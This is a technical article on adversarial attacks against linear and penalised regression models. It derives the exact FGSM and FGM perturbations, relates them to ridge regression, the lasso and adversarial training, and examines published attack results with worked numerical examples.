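# Adversarial perturbations of linear and penalised regression models

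## Linear regression, penalties and one-step attacks

Linear regression predicts a number, the response, from a weighted sum of measured quantities, the features. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the features, chosen to make the prediction as wrong as possible. Most research on such perturbations concerns neural networks, where finding the worst one is a hard optimisation problem, but in linear regression the worst perturbation has an exact formula. This formula also connects the attack with ridge regression and the lasso, two older methods that statisticians devised to make estimates more stable and models easier to interpret.

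### Least squares and three penalties

Take n observations. Observation i has p features, collected in a vector xᵢ, and a response yᵢ. Stacking the feature vectors as rows gives a matrix X, and the linear model is

y = Xβ + noise,

where β holds one coefficient per feature and the noise averages zero. For any candidate β, the model predicts xᵢᵀβ, and the residual eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ is the observed response minus that prediction. A positive residual means the prediction was too low. Least squares chooses the β that minimises the mean squared error,

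MSE(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)².

If no feature is a linear combination of the others, the least-squares β is unique and equals (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. If there are more features than observations, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit equally well. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2017) point out in *Sparsity, the Lasso, and Friends* that this is bad for interpretation, because at least one feature will have a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative coefficient in another. Even a unique solution can be inaccurate. With noise of variance σ², the average squared error between the fitted values and the true regression function is σ²p/n, so each added feature increases the error.

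The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large coefficients, which accepts some bias in return for less variance. Three versions matter here:

- Ridge regression minimises MSE(β) + λ‖β‖₂².
- The lasso minimises MSE(β) + λ‖β‖₁.
- The square-root lasso minimises √MSE(β) + λ‖β‖₁.

The symbol ‖β‖₂² stands for the sum of the squared coefficients and ‖β‖₁ for the sum of their absolute values. The number λ ≥ 0 is the penalty weight, and at λ = 0 all three methods reduce to least squares. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses this scaling, but many other sources do not. Tibshirani and Wasserman start from half the sum of squared residuals, so multiplying their λ by 2/n gives the one above. The original lasso paper, *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996), defines the method without λ, by minimising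 the squared error subject to a cap t on ‖β‖₁. Every cap corresponds to some penalty weight, though which one depends on the data.

The lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero and ridge regression almost never does, because their penalties behave differently near zero. Shrinking a coefficient from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the lasso penalty by 0.01λ, the same amount as shrinking it from 5.02 to 5.01. The ridge penalty falls by only 0.0003λ in the first case and by about 0.1λ in the second. Under ridge, a feature with even a slight relation to the response therefore keeps a small coefficient. Under the lasso, the best value for a coefficient is zero if the feature cannot reduce the mean squared error at a rate of at least λ per unit of coefficient.

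Tibshirani explains the same fact with a picture for two features, in which the two coefficients are the axes of a plane. The points with |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ t form a square standing on one corner, and the points with equal squared error form ellipses around the least-squares solution. As an ellipse grows, it often first touches the square at a corner, where one of the coefficients is zero. The corresponding region for ridge regression is a disc, which has no corners.

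Ridge regression and the lasso have simple formulas when XᵀX/n is the identity matrix, meaning that the features are orthogonal and each has mean square one. If b is the least-squares coefficient of a feature, ridge regression returns b/(1 + λ), which is zero only if b is zero. The lasso moves b towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to exactly zero if |b| ≤ λ/2.

*Square-Root Lasso* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang, 2010) introduced the square root in the third method so that λ could be set without knowing σ, the standard deviation of the noise. A good λ is just large enough to outweigh the noise in the gradient of the loss at the true coefficients. For the lasso, this gradient is proportional to σ, which is hard to estimate when features far outnumber observations. Taking the square root of the loss divides the gradient by the size of the noise, so σ cancels. With 100 observations, 50 features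 of mean square one and the constants the paper suggests, its simplest formula gives λ ≈ 0.36 for the square-root lasso, whatever the value of σ. The corresponding value for the lasso is 0.72σ.

### Norms and the dual norm

An attacker who could change the features without limit could produce any prediction. The attacker may therefore only add a perturbation Δx with ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ, where δ is the attack size and ‖·‖ is a norm, a way of measuring the length of a vector. Under the maximum norm ‖Δx‖∞, the largest absolute entry, the attacker may shift every feature by up to δ at once. Under the Euclidean norm ‖Δx‖₂, the ordinary straight-line distance, a larger shift in one feature leaves less room for shifts in the others.

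With two features, we can draw this on a plot whose axes are now the features, with the input marked x. A per-feature limit lets the attacker reach any point of a square with sides 2δ centred on x, while a Euclidean limit allows a disc of radius δ around x. A linear model gives the same prediction everywhere along a line perpendicular to β, and the prediction rises as that line slides in the direction of β. The attacker therefore raises the prediction most by moving the input to the last point of the region that the sliding line touches. On the square this is a corner, or any point on one side if one coefficient is zero. On the disc it is the point at distance δ from x in the direction of β.

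For β = (4, 3) and δ = 1 the numbers come out as follows.

| Limit on the attacker | Region | Best perturbation | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature moves by at most 1 | Square | (1, 1) | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Euclidean distance at most 1 | Disc | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 |

The last column shows the dual norm of β, the largest change in a linear prediction that an input change of norm one can cause:

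‖β‖\* = max |uᵀβ| over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

For per-feature limits, the dual norm is ‖β‖₁, which is 7 here. Each product uⱼβⱼ is at most |βⱼ|, and setting every uⱼ to the sign of βⱼ reaches all these maxima at once. For Euclidean limits, the dual norm is ‖β‖₂, which is 5 here, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds uᵀβ by the product of the two lengths. An attack of size δ multiplies the maximum of uᵀβ by δ.

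The attacker's square lies in the plane of the features, while the tilted square in Tibshirani's picture of the lasso lies in the plane of the coefficients. The dual norm connects the two planes. A cap on each feature's movement leads to the sum of absolute coefficients that appears in the lasso, and a cap on the Euclidean length of the whole movement leads to the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector, whose square appears in ridge regression.

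### The fast gradient sign method and the fast gradient method

A one-step attack computes a perturbation from a single gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The best-known example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It applies to any model whose loss ℓ has such a gradient. Write g = ∇ₓℓ(x, y) for the vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases, with the coefficients and the response held still. For a small perturbation the loss rises by roughly gᵀΔx. That is a linear function of Δx, so the picture of the square and the disc carries over with g in the place of β:

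FGSM: Δx = δ sign(g)

FGM: Δx = δ g/‖g‖₂

FGSM moves to a corner of the square, while the fast gradient method (FGM) moves a Euclidean distance δ along the gradient. If g = (−4, 3) and δ = 0.1, FGSM adds (−0.1, 0.1) and FGM adds (−0.08, 0.06). FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves a feature with a small entry as far as one with a large entry.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives both formulas and treats FGM as the Euclidean counterpart of FGSM. But "FGM" sometimes refers to the whole family of methods because, according to *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), researchers dropped the word "sign" when they extended FGSM to other norms.

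Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM while arguing that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, which are easy to attack. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. One of their tests used logistic regression, a linear model for two-way classification, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images after an FGSM attack with δ = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For this model, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the limit δ.

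A single step can fail against a neural network because the gradient changes direction as the input changes. Dong and colleagues attacked the image classifier Inception v3 and succeeded on 72.3% of images with FGSM, which takes one step, and on 100% with a version that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. In linear regression, the gradient keeps the same direction throughout the attack, so taking more steps doesn't make the attack more effective.

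### Attacking a model, attacking its data, and training against attacks

The same formula for Δx appears in three different situations, and mixing them up causes much confusion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, which separates the first two situations.

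In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a new input to a trained model. The model's coefficients stay fixed, and only the prediction for that input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the 3s and 7s in this setting.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, which changes the model's coefficients and therefore every later prediction, even for unaltered inputs. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) studies poisoning of linear regression on data from health care, loan assessment and real estate. Its attacker solves an optimisation problem that targets the model fitted to the corrupted data. A cruder procedure, attack-then-refit, perturbs the training inputs once against a fitted model and then refits the model. This counts as poisoning in that it changes the training data, but the perturbation maximises the error of the old coefficients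 and is not guaranteed to do the most harm to the new ones.

Adversarial training is a defence, and it needs no actual attacker. The modeller asks which coefficients would do best if every training input suffered its worst allowed perturbation, and minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max (yᵢ − (xᵢ + Δxᵢ)ᵀβ)², with each maximum over ‖Δxᵢ‖ ≤ δ.

Because the maximum is inside the minimisation, the attack is recomputed for each candidate β, whereas attack-then-refit keeps the perturbations fixed while refitting the model. Goodfellow and colleagues also recomputed their attacks throughout training, but their objective weighted the clean and attacked losses equally, while the formula above includes only the attacked loss. In one of their neural networks for recognising digits, this training cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

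Terms in the literature do not always reflect these differences. Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, uses "FGSM" for a way of estimating regression coefficients, so the attack and the defence share a name. Zuo also writes λ for the attack size, while most statisticians use it for the penalty weight. The two quantities are related, but they have different values and units.

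The objective above lets the attacker move every observation by up to δ. An alternative is to limit the root mean square of the movements, so that the attacker can move some observations further by leaving others alone. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) treats both as cases of one family of robust regression problems. When movements are measured per feature, the root-mean-square limit leads to the square-root lasso, and the separate limit on each observation leads to adversarial training.

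### A small data set

Four observations of two features are enough to work through the calculations by hand. Each feature takes the values 1 and −1, and the four observations cover the four combinations:

x₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1), x₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1), y = (5.5, 0.5, −4.5, −1.5).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two columns of X, so each lists one feature across all four observations. Both features and the response average zero, and the model therefore needs no intercept. The columns are also orthogonal (their entrywise products sum to zero) and each has squared length 4, which makes XᵀX four times the identity matrix. Least squares then comes down to two separate averages:

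β₁ = (5.5 + 0.5 + 4.5 + 1.5)/4 = 3

β₂ = (5.5 − 0.5 − 4.5 + 1.5)/4 = 0.5

| Observation | x₁ | x₂ | Response y | Prediction 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2 |

Every prediction is off by 2, so the mean squared error is 4. The residuals equal 2x₁x₂, which no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can reproduce.

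## How a one-step attack changes the predictions of a fitted model

In the small data set, every least-squares prediction is off by 2. An attacker who knows the coefficients, 3 and 0.5, can increase each error by the same amount, and a short calculation gives that amount for any linear model.

### The attacked prediction and its error

Take one observation with features x, response y and residual e = y − xᵀβ. Raising feature j slightly raises the prediction by βⱼ times the change and lowers the residual by as much. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the features is therefore

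g = ∇ₓ(y − xᵀβ)² = −2eβ.

This is a multiple of β wherever the input lies. The residual only sets its length and decides whether it points along β or against it. The FGSM perturbation is then

Δx = δ sign(−2eβ) = −δ sign(e) sign(β).

Suppose the prediction is too low, so that e is positive. FGSM then lowers every feature with a positive coefficient and raises every feature with a negative one, and both kinds of change push the prediction lower still. If the prediction is too high, all the signs flip. Feature j contributes −δ sign(e)|βⱼ| to the change, and adding up the features gives

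Δxᵀβ = −δ sign(e)‖β‖₁.

The prediction moves away from the response by δ‖β‖₁. The residual keeps its sign and grows by that amount, and the squared error becomes

(|e| + δ‖β‖₁)².

For FGM, dividing the gradient by its length cancels the factor 2|e| and leaves Δx = −δ sign(e)β/‖β‖₂. The prediction moves by δ‖β‖₂, and the squared error becomes (|e| + δ‖β‖₂)². In each attack, the prediction moves by the same amount for every observation, however well the model predicted it.

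In the small data set ‖β‖₁ = 3.5, so an FGSM attack with δ = 0.1 shifts each prediction by 0.35.

| Observation | Residual | Attacked input | Attacked prediction | Attacked residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0.9, 0.9) | 3.15 | 2.35 |
| 2 | −2 | (1.1, −0.9) | 2.85 | −2.35 |
| 3 | −2 | (−0.9, 1.1) | −2.15 | −2.35 |
| 4 | 2 | (−1.1, −1.1) | −3.85 | 2.35 |

FGSM raises the mean squared error from 4 to 2.35² = 5.5225, or by 38%, although it changes no feature by more than a tenth of its size. FGM with δ = 0.1 shifts each prediction by 0.304 and raises the error to 5.309. This increase is smaller partly because FGM limits the Euclidean length of the step to 0.1, while the FGSM step has a length of 0.141.

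Multiplying out the square and averaging over the data shows where the damage comes from. With ‖β‖\* for whichever dual norm applies,

attacked MSE = MSE + 2δ‖β‖\* · (mean of |e|) + δ²‖β‖\*².

For FGSM in the example, this is 4 + 1.4 + 0.1225. Nearly all of the rise comes from the middle term, which is present only because the attacker knows y, or can guess it well enough to tell which side of it each prediction lies on. Pushing all four predictions up by 0.35 would move two closer to their responses and two further away, and the error would reach only 4.1225. Random noise raises the error even less. If each feature independently moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the expected error is 4.0925. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about neural networks, noting that zero-mean noise has, on average, no component along the direction that affects the output.

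The mean of |e| is often missing from published results, but it cannot exceed the root mean squared error. From this, Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derive bounds that need only the ordinary error and the norm:

MSE + δ²‖β‖\*² ≤ attacked MSE ≤ (√MSE + δ‖β‖\*)².

The upper bound is at most twice the lower bound. In the small data set, the attacked error equals the upper bound because all four residuals have the same size.

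### Why more steps cannot do more damage

Let Δx be any perturbation within the limit, found by any method. The new residual is e − Δxᵀβ, and

|e − Δxᵀβ| ≤ |e| + |Δxᵀβ| ≤ |e| + δ‖β‖\*.

The first inequality is the triangle inequality, and the second follows from the definition of the dual norm. FGSM attains the final value under per-feature limits and FGM attains it under Euclidean limits, so no other perturbation within the same limit can do better. Ribeiro and Schön prove this with Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to other pairs of norms. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) uses the dual norm to cover arbitrary norms.

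The basic iterative method (BIM) divides the attack into T steps of size δ/T and recomputes the gradient after each. The residual grows with each step but never changes sign, so every step has the same direction, and after T steps the input reaches the same corner that FGSM reaches in one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes many steps, and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted region. It often starts from a random point in that region, which in a linear model can weaken the attack but never strengthen it. With T steps of δ/T, a feature moves at most δ in total, so if it starts on the wrong side of its original value, it can't reach the edge. If the starting points are uniform and the gradient keeps its direction, features end up on average three quarters of the permitted distance from their original values.

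The argument also holds when the features are bounded, as with pixels that must stay between 0 and 1. Each feature then has its own permitted interval, and the worst input puts every feature at one end of its interval. One full step followed by clipping produces this input.

The one exception is when e = 0. The gradient is then zero and a one-step attack leaves the input unchanged, although moving the prediction in either direction would raise the squared error to δ²‖β‖\*². This matters for a model that fits its training data exactly, because an FGSM attack on those data would change nothing and would wrongly suggest that the model is immune. The attacker can avoid this problem by using an iterated attack from a random starting point or by picking one of the two directions arbitrarily.

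### The role of the penalty

A ridge or lasso penalty depends on β and not on x, so it adds nothing to the input gradient, and the attacker doesn't need λ once the model is fitted. The same attack changes the predictions of two models with the same coefficients by the same amount, even if one was fitted by least squares and the other by the lasso.

The penalty affects the attack by changing the fitted coefficients. A feature with a zero coefficient has a zero entry in the gradient, so neither FGSM nor FGM changes that feature. In the small data set, the lasso with λ = 1 gives the coefficients 2.5 and 0. An attack with δ = 0.1 therefore changes only x₁ and shifts each prediction by 0.25, compared with 0.35 for least squares.

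The lasso fit still ends up with the slightly larger error on these four observations. It starts from a mean squared error of 4.5 and the attack raises this to 5.5625, while least squares goes from 4 to 5.5225. The attack does less to the lasso fit, but not by enough to make up for the worse start. (On new data the comparison can turn out differently, since least squares has an advantage on the data it was fitted to.)

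### Why the damage grows with the number of features

If p features have coefficients of average absolute size m, FGSM shifts the prediction by δmp. Goodfellow and colleagues used this calculation to explain how changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output. The maximum norm of the perturbation is δ regardless of the number of features, but for a fixed m the shift grows in proportion to p, because the changes to the features all move the prediction in the same direction.

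If each input is shifted by +δ or −δ at random, the effects on the prediction mostly cancel. With p coefficients of equal size m, these random shifts typically move the prediction by about δm√p. FGSM moves it by δmp, which is a hundred times as much when p = 10,000. An FGM attack with Euclidean norm δ also moves the prediction by δm√p, because ‖β‖₂ = m√p.

All this assumes that the coefficients stay the same size as features are added, but they usually shrink. Ribeiro and Schön give an example in which the attack's effect grows anyway. The response y has variance 1, and each of p features equals y/√p plus independent noise of variance 1/p. A model that gives every feature the coefficient 1/√p averages out the noise and has a mean squared error of 1/p, so its predictions on unattacked data improve as p grows. But ‖β‖₁ = √p, so the shift caused by the attack grows too. For δ = 0.1 and normally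 distributed noise, the mean squared error under attack is about 1.2 at p = 100 and about 100 at p = 10,000. Under an FGM attack, the shift is 0.1 at every p because ‖β‖₂ stays at 1.

The growth in this example depends heavily on the units of the features, however. The standard deviation of each feature falls from 0.14 at p = 100 to 0.014 at p = 10,000, so the same δ goes from less than one standard deviation to about seven. If we multiply the features by √p to keep their spread constant, the coefficients become 1/p, ‖β‖₁ is 1 for every p, and the growth disappears. Ribeiro and Schön state the general rule that dividing the features by η and multiplying the coefficients by η leaves ordinary predictions unchanged but makes an attack of the same size act like one η times larger.

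The size of an attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the features. This is rarely a problem for images, because all pixels share one range. In a table that mixes metres, degrees and seconds, the same δ may be negligible for one column and large for another.

### A measured attack on path loss in a 5G network

Published attacks on plain linear regression are rare. Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) report one in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*. Their data come from a simulation of a base station and its users in central Boston. Their model predicts path loss (the weakening of the signal between station and user, in decibels) from measurements such as distance, angles of arrival, received power and time of arrival. They fitted the model by least squares to 40% of 105,842 records, then copied the coefficients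 into a one-layer neural network so that standard software could compute the input gradients. Their FGSM attack raised the mean squared error by 33%, from 38.51 to 51.40, and lowered R², the share of variance explained, from 0.80 to 0.72.

Legashev and colleagues do not report the coefficients, but we can use the bounds above to infer the shift δ‖β‖₁ from the increase in mean squared error. An increase from 38.51 to 51.40 requires a shift of between 0.96 and 3.59 decibels, or about 1.2 if the residuals are roughly normal. The typical error was already 6.2 decibels before the attack, so a modest shift is enough to explain the 33% increase.

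The attack size is less clear. The paper prints it as 1⁻¹⁰, which equals 1, as do the other sizes it lists, up to 1⁻⁷. Presumably the authors meant 10⁻¹⁰, in which case ‖β‖₁ would have to lie between about 10 and 36 billion. That is possible because the data include power in watts and time in seconds. A received signal carries a minute fraction of a watt, so without rescaling, the coefficient per watt could be very large. The attack would then act almost entirely through the power column, and a change of 10⁻¹⁰ metres or degrees would have almost no effect.

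Even on this reading, the reported results don't all fit the formula. The formula makes the shift proportional to δ, so increasing δ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ should push the mean squared error above 130. Legashev and colleagues say that larger sizes raise the error sharply, but also that the model is most vulnerable at 10⁻¹⁰ and that other settings make little difference. These claims can't both be right for a fixed linear model. The 33% figure is compatible with the formula but is not a test of it.

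### Handwritten digits

Most measurements of attacks on linear models are for classification, and the derivation needs only small changes to cover it. In logistic regression the response y is 1 or −1, and the model classifies an input by the sign of a score xᵀβ + b, where b is an intercept. The margin, y times the score, is positive when the classification is correct. Since the loss falls as the margin rises, FGSM moves x by −δy sign(β), which reduces the margin by δ‖β‖₁. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that no perturbation within the limit can increase the loss more, for any convex loss that never rises with the margin. The error rate under attack is then the share of inputs whose original margin is below δ‖β‖₁.

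In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on 3s and 7s, the 99% error rate at δ = 0.25 therefore means that 99% of the images had a margin below a quarter of ‖β‖₁. Margins can be this small because, in a clean image, blank pixels add nothing to the score and the contributions of the inked pixels partly cancel. In the attack, each of the 784 pixels can move the score in the wrong direction by a quarter of the size of its coefficient. The perturbation is the pattern of coefficient signs, which to a human eye bears no obvious relation to 3s or 7s.

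*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares FGSM with PGD and the Frank–Wolfe method in attacks on a logistic regression that classifies all ten digits. At each step, the Frank–Wolfe method moves towards the point in the permitted region that lies furthest in the direction of the gradient. The model classified 92.68% of 10,000 clean images correctly. The table gives its accuracy under attack, in per cent.

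| Attack | What δ limits | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Change in each pixel | 85.56 | 16.62 | 0.44 | 0.0 |
| Frank–Wolfe, 1 step | Sum of all changes | 92.63 | 92.24 | 91.88 | 87.22 |
| Frank–Wolfe, 3 steps | Sum of all changes | 92.63 | 92.24 | 91.88 | 87.21 |
| PGD, 1 step | Sum of all changes | 92.69 | 92.68 | 92.68 | 92.64 |
| PGD, 3 steps | Sum of all changes | 92.69 | 92.68 | 92.66 | 92.63 |

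The FGSM row isn't comparable with the others. At δ = 0.5, FGSM may change every pixel by 0.5, while the other attacks may change the whole image by a total of 0.5. When δ limits the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute coefficient, and the best attack changes only one pixel. The Frank–Wolfe attacks did almost exactly this, changing 1.00 pixels on average with one step and 1.01 with three.

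Two extra steps made the model misclassify one more image out of 10,000. This small gain is possible with ten classes because the gradient combines the coefficients of all the rival digits, weighted by the model's predicted probability for each, and these weights change as the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that a single perturbation usually cannot align with every class at once. The one-step attack is exact for two classes and, on this evidence, very nearly exact for ten.

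Projected gradient descent (PGD) barely changed the model's predictions at any perturbation size. It spread its small perturbation budget over more than 500 pixels, whereas the best attack changes only one. Taking more steps does not guarantee a stronger attack, and we can tell little about the strength of a PGD attack without knowing its step size and projection method.

### Android malware and a result that theory excludes

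Irawan and Atmajaya (2026), in *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, tested three linear detectors on about 100,000 Android apps. These were an elastic-net model, whose penalty combines those of ridge regression and the lasso; a logistic regression with a Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme errors; and an ensemble of the two. A PGD attack that changed each feature by at most 0.10 cut the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, by 68–84%.

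A collapse of this size fits the formula, since many small perturbations add up. Their other finding, that "Iterative PGD consistently outperforms FGSM," does not fit, because PGD can at best match FGSM against a single linear detector under equal limits.

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) attacked logistic regression and three neural networks on eleven tabular data sets. FGSM took one step of size δ, while BIM and PGD took ten steps of δ/10. As expected, the three attacks had nearly identical success rates at every δ on four of the numerical data sets. Logistic regression was the most vulnerable model on numerical data, and its failures often rose sharply at a particular δ, as they must when many inputs have similar margins.

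The elastic-net penalty, feature clipping and use of F1 in the Android study cannot explain the discrepancy. The penalty doesn't enter the input gradient, and one step is still optimal when features are clipped to a valid range. The worst perturbation lowers every app's margin, so it maximises both missed malware and false alarms, and therefore gives the lowest F1.

Unequal limits could explain it. If PGD takes ten steps of 0.02 and the software fails to pull the input back within the limit, the features move by 0.2 instead of 0.1. Something similar may have happened in one result from the benchmark by He and colleagues. Their standard setting for PGD changes each feature by at most 0.3, so on a data set with 105 features the Euclidean distance should be at most 0.3 × √105 ≈ 3.1. For PGD against logistic regression on that data set, they report an average distance of 4.42.

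A flat loss could also produce the result, because its gradient is zero, as it is at e = 0, where FGSM fails. One common version of the Huber loss for classification is exactly zero for every input with a margin above 1. FGSM does not change these inputs, which are the ones classified most confidently, while PGD may escape the flat region if it starts from a random point. Rounding can have the same effect in ordinary logistic regression when a predicted probability is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as 1.

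PGD may have a real advantage against the ensemble, because an average of two predicted probabilities is not a function of one weighted sum. Where the two models give a feature coefficients of opposite sign, the best direction can change during the attack. But this cannot explain the results for the individual detectors, and "consistently" suggests that PGD did better there too. Unequal limits are the simplest explanation because they would affect all three detectors in the same way, though the published abstract gives neither the step size nor the projection rule needed to check this.

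It is also unclear what a shift of 0.10 would mean for an app. An earlier paper by the same first author, Irawan, Bilski and Gwardys (2025), *Comparative features reduction investigation for Android malware detection on Boolean data*, used yes-or-no features, which might record, for example, whether an app requests a certain permission. If the 2026 data are of this kind, no real app corresponds to the attacked inputs, because a malware author could only switch whole features on or off. That attack also has an exact solution for a linear detector. An attacker allowed k switches would make the k that individually lower the malware score the most.

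## How attacked training data change the coefficients

Refitting a model to attacked data changes its coefficients. For least squares, an exact formula gives the change after one round of FGSM. The attack usually shrinks the coefficients, but an attacker who wants to move a particular coefficient can do so more effectively with a different perturbation.

### Refitting after one attack

In this example, attack-then-refit uses FGSM as the attack and least squares for both fits. The first fit has coefficients β and residuals e, and the attack leaves the responses unchanged.

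Write s for the vector of residual signs, with one entry per observation, and v for the vector of coefficient signs, with one entry per feature. Suppose that no residual and no coefficient is zero. FGSM moves observation i by −δsᵢv, so the feature matrix becomes

X̃ = X − δsvᵀ.

Every row of svᵀ is either v or −v, so the matrix has rank one. The attack moves all observations along the same line regardless of the number of features, and the direction depends on whether the prediction was too low or too high.

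The refitted coefficients β̃ satisfy the least-squares condition on the attacked data, X̃ᵀ(y − X̃β̃) = 0. The old coefficients leave residuals of e + δ‖β‖₁s on those data, because the attack increases every error by δ‖β‖₁. We also know that Xᵀe = 0, since β was a least-squares solution, and that sᵀe is the sum of the absolute residuals. Solving for the change in the coefficients gives

β̃ − β = −δ(X̃ᵀX̃/n)⁻¹[(mean|e| + δ‖β‖₁)v − ‖β‖₁Xᵀs/n].

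This is exact as long as the inverse exists. For small δ we can drop the terms in δ², which leaves

β̃ − β ≈ −δ(XᵀX/n)⁻¹[mean|e|·v − ‖β‖₁Xᵀs/n].

The term mean|e|·v pushes every coefficient towards zero. FGSM moves a feature with a positive coefficient against the sign of each residual. This makes the attacked feature negatively related to the old model's residuals, so refitting lowers its coefficient. The push is equally strong for all features, and a coefficient of 0.5 therefore falls by as much as a coefficient of 3.

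With FGM, β/‖β‖₂ replaces v and ‖β‖₂ replaces ‖β‖₁ in the formula. The perturbation of each feature is then proportional to its coefficient, and small coefficients shrink only slightly.

### When the residual signs are related to the features

The term ‖β‖₁Xᵀs/n comes from the δ‖β‖₁s that the attack adds to the residuals, where s contains the residual signs. If the features can partly predict these signs, refitting the model changes the coefficients to fit the predictable part. Regressing the signs on the features gives the coefficients (XᵀX/n)⁻¹Xᵀs/n. The term is zero under sign balance, meaning Xᵀs = 0.

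Least squares makes the features uncorrelated with the residuals, but not necessarily with the residuals' signs. If the noise is independent of the features, and the features have mean zero and mean square one, the entries of Xᵀs/n differ from zero only by chance, by roughly 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, the sign term then matters little unless ‖β‖₁ approaches a hundred times the average absolute residual.

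A coefficient can grow when the balance does not hold. For example, suppose a feature equals 1 for three observations with responses 8, 11 and 11, and −1 for three with responses −8, −11 and −11. The least-squares coefficient is 10. With δ = 0.1, FGSM moves the inputs of the two observations with responses ±8 outwards to ±1.1 and the other four inwards to ±0.9. Four of the six inputs are now smaller in magnitude and the responses are unchanged, so the refitted coefficient rises to 10.106.

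### Correlated features

Even under sign balance, the equal push may not shrink every coefficient, because (XᵀX/n)⁻¹ redistributes it. With two features of equal mean square, both coefficients always shrink, whatever the correlation between the features, but with three, a coefficient may not shrink.

Suppose that three features have mean zero and mean square one, that all their coefficients are positive, and that the average absolute residual is 2. The first two features are uncorrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.6 with the third. To first order, an attack with δ = 0.1 lowers the first two coefficients by 0.286 each and raises the third by 0.143. The third feature partly duplicates the other two, so its coefficient rises to compensate for the decrease in theirs, and this outweighs the attack's direct downward effect on it.

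The sum of the absolute coefficients still falls. Under sign balance, its first-order change is −δ·mean|e|·vᵀ(XᵀX/n)⁻¹v, which is always negative.

### The small data set

In the small data set, s = (1, −1, −1, 1) and v = (1, 1). Both features are orthogonal to s, so sign balance holds, and XᵀX/n is the identity matrix. The exact formula then simplifies, and each coefficient falls by

δ(2 + 3.5δ)/(1 + 2δ²).

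| Attack size δ | First-order formula | Exact refit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) |
| 0.1 | (2.8, 0.3) | (2.770, 0.270) |
| 0.2 | (2.6, 0.1) | (2.5, 0) |
| 0.3 | (2.4, −0.1) | (2.225, −0.275) |
| 0.5 | (2, −0.5) | (1.75, −0.75) |

At δ = 0.2 the refit gives the same coefficients as the lasso with λ = 1. As λ rises further, the lasso keeps the second coefficient at zero, and at λ = 1.5 it gives (2.25, 0). As δ rises further, the refit's second coefficient becomes negative, because the perturbation was computed for a positive coefficient and keeps pushing in the same direction after the sign changes. A single refit therefore does not select features, since a coefficient is zero only if δ has exactly the right value.

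Repeating the procedure does not help. At δ = 0.3, the refitted model has coefficients (2.225, −0.275). Attacking the original inputs again with this model reverses the FGSM perturbation of the second input, because its coefficient is now negative, and the next refit gives (2.301, 1.199). Another round returns the coefficients to (2.225, −0.275), and they keep alternating between these two pairs.

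At δ = 0.1, no residual or coefficient changes sign after the refit, so an attack on the refitted model perturbs the inputs exactly as before, and refitting again gives the same coefficients. In this case the refit also solves the adversarial training problem, which recomputes the attack for every candidate model.

This attack is weak as poisoning. The refitted model for δ = 0.1 has a mean squared error of 4.106 on the original data, up from 4, whereas the same perturbations raised the error to 5.5225 when applied directly to the inputs of the fitted model. The original least squares coefficients minimise the error on the original data, so a small change in them raises that error very little. The coefficients move by an amount proportional to δ, and the error rises only in proportion to δ².

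### Moving one chosen coefficient

Suppose an attacker wants to lower the first coefficient in the small data set and may still change each feature by at most 0.1. They can scale x₁ up by 10% and add a tenth of the original x₁ to x₂. Least squares then gives (2.682, 0.5), so the first coefficient falls further than under FGSM and the second does not change. Scaling x₁ down by 10% and subtracting a tenth of the original x₁ from x₂ instead gives (3.389, 0.5), an increase that FGSM could not produce here.

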